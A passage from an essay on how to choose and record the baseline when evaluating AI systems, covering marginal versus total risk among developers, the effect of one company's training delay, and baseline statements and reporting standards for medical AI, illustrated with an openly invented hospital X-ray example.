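p(1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>.

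| Each developer's own risk | What the third developer adds | Total risk from all three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 percentage points | 2.97% |
| 80% | 3.2 percentage points | 99.2% |

When each risk is small, the existence of other developers is almost no excuse. If three developers each pose an independent 1% risk, the third adds 0.98 points, and the total risk is about three times that. If each poses an 80% risk, the third adds only 3.2 points, while the total is 99.2%, or 31 times as much. All three could then truthfully say that stopping alone would barely help. But their marginal risks add up to only 9.6 points, so nobody takes responsibility for the remaining 90 or so.

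The excuse that other companies' models already pose similar risks is therefore most convincing when the total risk is highest. This is a good reason to report the total risk as well as the added risk, as Anthropic's policy now requires.

Courts have faced this problem with asbestos. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a worker has worked at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at its mine. Some legal systems hold every operator liable anyway, because otherwise none would have to pay for a harm that all of them caused. AI companies might likewise be liable even if another company would have caused the same harm. A company that once used a safeguard would also struggle to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the harm the safeguard was meant to prevent.

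Williams and colleagues point out that an aircraft manufacturer could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor's aircraft had killed more people. The comparison is fair, but aviation regulators can ground the competitor's aircraft. An AI company can't stop a careless developer but a government can, so a government has much less reason than a company to accept that developer as the baseline.

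Without such a regulator, weaker safeguards can spread. Williams and colleagues describe a sudden version, in which one company abandons a safeguard and several others immediately follow. The spread could also start without bad intent. Under its framework, Meta also weighs the benefits of a release if a model falls below its critical threshold, so it might reasonably release one with lighter safeguards. Other companies could then use Meta's model as their baseline, even if their own releases lacked the benefits that justified Meta's decision.

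### The measured value of restraint

If the baseline assumes that other companies carry on as before, one company's caution also seems to have almost no benefit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

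Such a small effect is plausible even if six weeks is a serious sacrifice for Anthropic. Suppose company A would build the first dangerous system on day 100, B on day 103 and C on day 110. The table shows the effect of a six-week (42-day) delay.

| Who delays | First dangerous system | Days gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 100 | 0 |
| A alone | Day 103 | 3 |
| B alone | Day 100 | 0 |
| C alone | Day 100 | 0 |
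| A and B | Day 110 | 10 |
| All three | Day 142 | 42 |

If each company delays alone, the three delays gain a total of 3 days, but a joint delay gains 42. A study that measured each company's delay against the others' expected behaviour would correctly show that B and C achieve nothing by waiting. If both therefore chose not to wait, they would help keep the benefit of A's delay at 3 days.

The estimate of 3 days also leaves out A's influence on its rivals. If A's delay raises the chance that all three companies delay by 10 percentage points, it gains another 0.1 × (42 − 3) = 3.9 days on average, which is more than the 3 days it gains directly. Lowering a safeguard can likewise make rivals more likely to lower theirs, so a company that counts its good influence on rivals should also count its bad influence.

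Companies can change this calculation by making conditional promises. If B and C credibly promise to delay whenever A does, A's delay gains 42 days instead of 3. Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors if all of them have strong safety measures is such a promise. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly calls for collective action among the leading companies, combined with government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier. Monitoring is essential because A's delay gains only 3 days if B and C secretly continue.

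## Writing the baseline down and having it checked

People have little reason to trust a company's promise to match a rival's caution, or a claim that an AI tool prevents 40 missed fractures, if nobody can check the baseline used. Somebody should write that baseline down, preferably before anyone knows the result, in enough detail for an outsider to disagree with it.

### What a baseline statement contains

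A baseline statement records, in about a page, what an assessor compared a deployment with and why. This one is for the hospital whose manager is deciding whether to buy the X-ray tool. The hospital, the trial and the staffing details are all invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| The decision and the people affected | Whether to sign a one-year contract for the AI tool from February 2027. Patients with a suspected broken bone, about 10,000 X-rays a year |
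| Alternatives considered, and why any was dropped | Rule-based alert; radiographer's second look on every shift. Dropped: a radiographer on the worst shifts only (the hospital advertised the post twice and nobody applied) |
| Baseline chosen, and the reason | Junior doctor alone, because patients will go on getting this if the hospital doesn't sign |
| Resources the baseline had | Doctors in their second year of training, about four minutes per image, textbooks, a radiologist on the phone, no AI |
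| How and when it was measured | October 2025 to September 2026. The hospital chose at random which weeks the doctors had the tool, and a radiologist re-read every image |
| Result, including at least two other baselines | 40 fewer misses a year than the doctor alone (60 against 100), for £40,000. 30 fewer than with the alert (90), for £10,000 more. 10 more than with the second look (50), for £20,000 less |
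| When it goes out of date | February 2028, or earlier if the company changes the tool, the hospital hires a radiographer or the doctors start using another AI system |

The entry on dropped alternatives is the easiest to leave out and often the most useful. Without it, a reader wouldn't know that a part-time radiographer could have cut the misses to 55 for the price of the tool. The reason given for dropping an alternative should be one that somebody else can check, such as "nobody applied" rather than "not practical".

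The statement should give totals as well as differences, and show how uncertain each figure is. In the trial, each arrangement covered about 5,000 X-rays, with 50 misses without the tool and 30 with it. Doubling the difference to cover a full year gives 40 fewer misses with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 75. The second look was not part of the trial. If its figure of 50 comes from a neighbouring hospital, the statement should mention that, because the patients there may differ.

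If the baseline is human performance, as it is here, the entry on resources needs the most care. The checklist for human baselines by Wei and colleagues covers it in more detail.

### What the existing standards require

Researchers who follow published reporting standards already record some of this. CONSORT is a checklist for reports of randomised trials, and *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) extends it to medical AI. The extension, CONSORT-AI, adds 14 items, including the version of the AI system and how its output affected decisions. None of the 14 covers the reason for choosing the comparator.

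The original checklist requires enough detail about each group's treatment for someone else to repeat it. In their notes, Liu and colleagues add that researchers should report poor-quality data in the control group too, since a blurred scan hampers a radiologist as well as an AI system. Researchers should also describe what information the comparator gave doctors and how the doctors used it. Readers should therefore learn what treatment the control group received, but they may not learn why the researchers chose it.

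Economic evaluations, which weigh costs as well as outcomes, have a separate checklist called CHEERS-AI. *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards for Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence* (Elvidge, Hawksworth and colleagues, 2024) sets it out, adding 10 items to the 28 in an older checklist, CHEERS. Authors must describe the options they compare, say why they chose them, and explain how they expect the AI system to improve on the standard of care. They don't have to list the options they left out, so an author could give a good reason for comparing the X-ray tool with a junior doctor without mentioning radiographers.

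*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has stricter rules on timing and independence. Researchers should justify the control condition, name it in the title and register their plan publicly before they collect data. They should record who had authority over the design, analysis and publication, and flag any support from a company whose product they are testing. The guidelines also include a template for claims. Filled in for the hospital, it would read roughly like this:

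> Over one year, among patients with a suspected fracture at this hospital, giving the junior doctor the AI tool caused an estimated 40 fewer missed fractures per 10,000 X-rays (95% confidence interval 5 to 75) than having the junior doctor work alone. Applying this estimate to other hospitals requires more evidence.

A company that can't complete the part after "compared with" doesn't have a result yet.

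*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* includes a scoring sheet for assessing AI systems. Assessors give separate marks, on a four-step scale, for how thoroughly a team considered alternatives and how well the AI system compares with them. A team that considered only the existing approach gets "Basic" for its process. To get "Industry-Leading", it must have explored a sufficient number of non-AI alternatives in great depth. The top mark for outcomes requires strong reason to believe that the system beats both the status quo and those alternatives on all key dimensions.

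The X-ray tool couldn't get the top mark for outcomes, because the radiographer misses fewer fractures. The separate mark for process matters because a careless assessor might give a higher mark for outcomes to a team that never considered a radiographer.

| What has to be recorded | CONSORT-AI | CHEERS-AI | 2026 trial guidelines | Assurance scoring sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the comparator was | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
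| Why it was chosen | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Which options were considered and dropped | No | No | No | Partly |
| Results under other baselines | No | No | No | Yes |
| When the comparison goes out of date | No | No | Partly | No |

The last row is marked "partly" because of a rule that authors should state when readers must not extend a finding to other settings or times. The two newest documents have had little testing. Nobody has yet shown that following the trial guidelines improves research. The scoring sheet's developers have tried it on two AI systems and discussed it with six experts.

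### How well published studies describe their comparators

Trials of medical AI follow the CONSORT-AI checklist fairly closely. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 trials and found that the median trial met 90% of the requirements, although only 10 trials mentioned the checklist. Of the 52 journals that published the trials, 3 endorsed or required the checklist. But a trial can meet every requirement without giving a reason for its comparator, so the 90% figure is no evidence that researchers chose their comparators well.

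Economic evaluations look weaker. Campione, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Health economic evaluations of digital health technologies*, reviewed 51 evaluations published between 2020 and 2024. On average, these met about 72% of the reporting requirements, and the five that involved AI met about 63%. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI studies because the reviewers scored them against the longer CHEERS-AI checklist, which came out only in 2024. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* found that 7 of 18 evaluations of AI eye screening reported using CHEERS and none mentioned CHEERS-AI, though most were published before CHEERS-AI came out.

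Campione and colleagues also found that some evaluations gave no reason for the strategies they compared. Among the 21 studies whose main purpose was economic, 18 used standard care as the comparator and only 2 had two control groups.

A few studies include a second baseline. *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* (El Arab and Al Moosa, 2025) summarises 19 studies, most of which compared AI with usual care. One, on eye screening for people with diabetes in rural China, compared AI with screening by an ophthalmologist and with no screening. The second comparison is useful because some villages have no ophthalmologist.

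A short label can leave out important details of the baseline. A study from California evaluated an AI platform for managing the medicines of high-risk patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, and reported savings of $14 million a year. El Arab and Al Moosa list the comparator as standard medication management. Vithlani, Hawksworth and colleagues (2023), in *Economic evaluations of artificial intelligence-based healthcare interventions*, list it as the same patients before the programme started. Both descriptions can be true, but only the second shows that the study compared costs before and after. Because the programme was for high-risk patients, regression to the mean could account for some of the savings.

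Published results are also very favourable to AI. In Gao, Hong and colleagues (2026), *Assessing the Value for Money of AI-Assisted Technologies for Older Adults*, 21 of 40 evaluations found that AI saved money and another 17 found it cost-effective. These results may overstate AI's value, because the evaluators often took its costs from assumptions, expert opinion or the manufacturer's quotes, and studies with disappointing results may never have been published. AI may still be good value in almost every case, but it would be easier to tell if researchers had registered their comparators in advance.

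### Who should choose

The developer knows the tool best but gains from a flattering comparison. Vithlani and colleagues consider it a very serious limitation if an AI system's developer also funded its economic evaluation. Industry funded 5 of the 21 studies they reviewed and co-funded 2 more with universities, although the money didn't necessarily come from the developer.

The buyer knows what its staff do now and bears the consequences of a bad choice. But a manager who has already promised the board an AI project has a reason to prefer a weak baseline. A small hospital may have nobody with the time to investigate alternatives. And if a hundred hospitals each choose their own baseline, their results become hard to combine.

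A regulator can hold every company to the same comparator, as Germany's G-BA does for drugs, but it is less likely to know what happens on the night shift in a particular hospital.

An outside evaluator can be free of these interests, depending on who pays. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* defines a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, that includes another department of the same company, which isn't independent enough to choose the baseline. Outsiders may also lack information. The paper's lowest overall grade is for systems whose assessors didn't get enough access to evaluate them.

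The buyer or regulator should choose the main baseline, because they decide what happens if they turn the tool down. The developer can propose another and argue for it in public. An outside evaluator can then check that the hospital works as described in the statement, for instance by looking at a sample of last month's X-rays. In tests of dangerous capabilities, there is no buyer to speak for the people at risk, so a regulator or an outside evaluator should choose the baseline.

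The choice should come before the study, when neither the X-ray company nor its critics can be sure which comparator will suit them.

Choosing afterwards also makes it easier to mistake luck for a benefit. Suppose a company runs separate trials of its tool against four comparators, all exactly as good as the tool. Each trial has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant advantage by luck. The chance that at least one does is

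1 − 0.975<sup>4</sup> = 9.6%,

so a company that can pick its comparator afterwards is almost four times as likely to have a false success to advertise.

Checking should continue after publication. The 2026 trial guidelines recommend that researchers share their data and that other people reanalyse the data in different but defensible ways. They cite evidence from the social and behavioural sciences that 74% of such reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original, but only 34% came close to its numbers. A different baseline could change a result more than a different statistical method, but outsiders can test this only if somebody has measured the other baseline.

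### What independent choice costs

The most obvious drawback of having somebody independent choose the baseline is delay. If the invented hospital waits two months for this, it will miss about 7 more fractures than it would have with the tool (40 × 2/12 = 6.7). If the wider comparison then leads the hospital to hire the radiographer instead of buying the tool, it will miss 10 fewer fractures a year than with the tool, or 50 fewer over five years. Counting only missed fractures, the wait is worthwhile if the chance of that change in decision is above 6.7/50, or about 13%. An agency could avoid most of the delay by choosing one set of comparators in advance for all fracture tools.

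A comparator can also become outdated during the trial. A company might start testing its tool against doctors working alone and finish after most hospitals have bought an earlier AI product. Dropping the original comparison would waste the trial and let the company pick a new comparator that favours its tool. It is better to keep the registered comparator for the main result and add an estimate against the new practice, labelled as a later addition. In a long trial, whoever chose the comparator could also schedule a check halfway through to see whether practice has changed and, if it has, add a third group.

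The hardest problem to avoid is that a standard baseline may not fit an unusual deployment. An official list is likely to reflect large hospitals. If it requires every fracture tool to match a radiologist, a clinic on an island with no doctor may lose a tool that would have helped its patients. Developers should therefore be able to ask for a different baseline if they can show, for example from staffing records, that the intended users don't have the standard one. Approval on that basis should cover only similar places. Otherwise, a company could win approval by showing that its tool is better than having no doctor, then sell it to city hospitals that have radiologists.

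Having an independent party choose the baseline is worth these drawbacks mainly where a mistake could seriously harm people who had no say in the decision. An office that wants software to tidy up its meeting notes can choose its own baseline and write it down in a few lines.
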